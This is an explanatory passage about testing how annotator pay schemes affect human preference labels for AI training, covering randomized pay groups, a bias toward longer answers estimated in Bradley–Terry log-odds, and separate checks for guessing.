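Finally, a developer who plans to change the pay should first try it on a random subset of annotators. Comparing labels from before and after a change doesn't work well, because other things tend to change too. Infobae mentions a designer who earned $21 an hour labelling videos for Meta until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16. Any change in the labels could have come from the lower rate, from resentment, or because people who refused the new rate had left.

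In a randomized test, one group is paid by time and the other per task, at rates that should give the same hourly earnings. Both groups label pairs from the same pool, and the developer compares how often each picks the longer answer. If the share is 62% under time pay and 68% under per-task pay, answer quality can't explain the difference, because it is the same for both groups. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference corresponds to an extra lean toward longer answers of roughly 0.26 in log-odds under per-task pay. The developer can estimate this without knowing which answers are really better.

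Guessing would pull the share the other way. If the per-task group reversed a random 20% of its labels but didn't favor longer answers any more than before, its share would fall from 62% to about 57%. A group that both guessed more and favored longer answers more could stay close to 62% and appear unaffected. The developer could estimate guessing separately by including some pairs with an obvious winner, with the shorter answer better in half of them.
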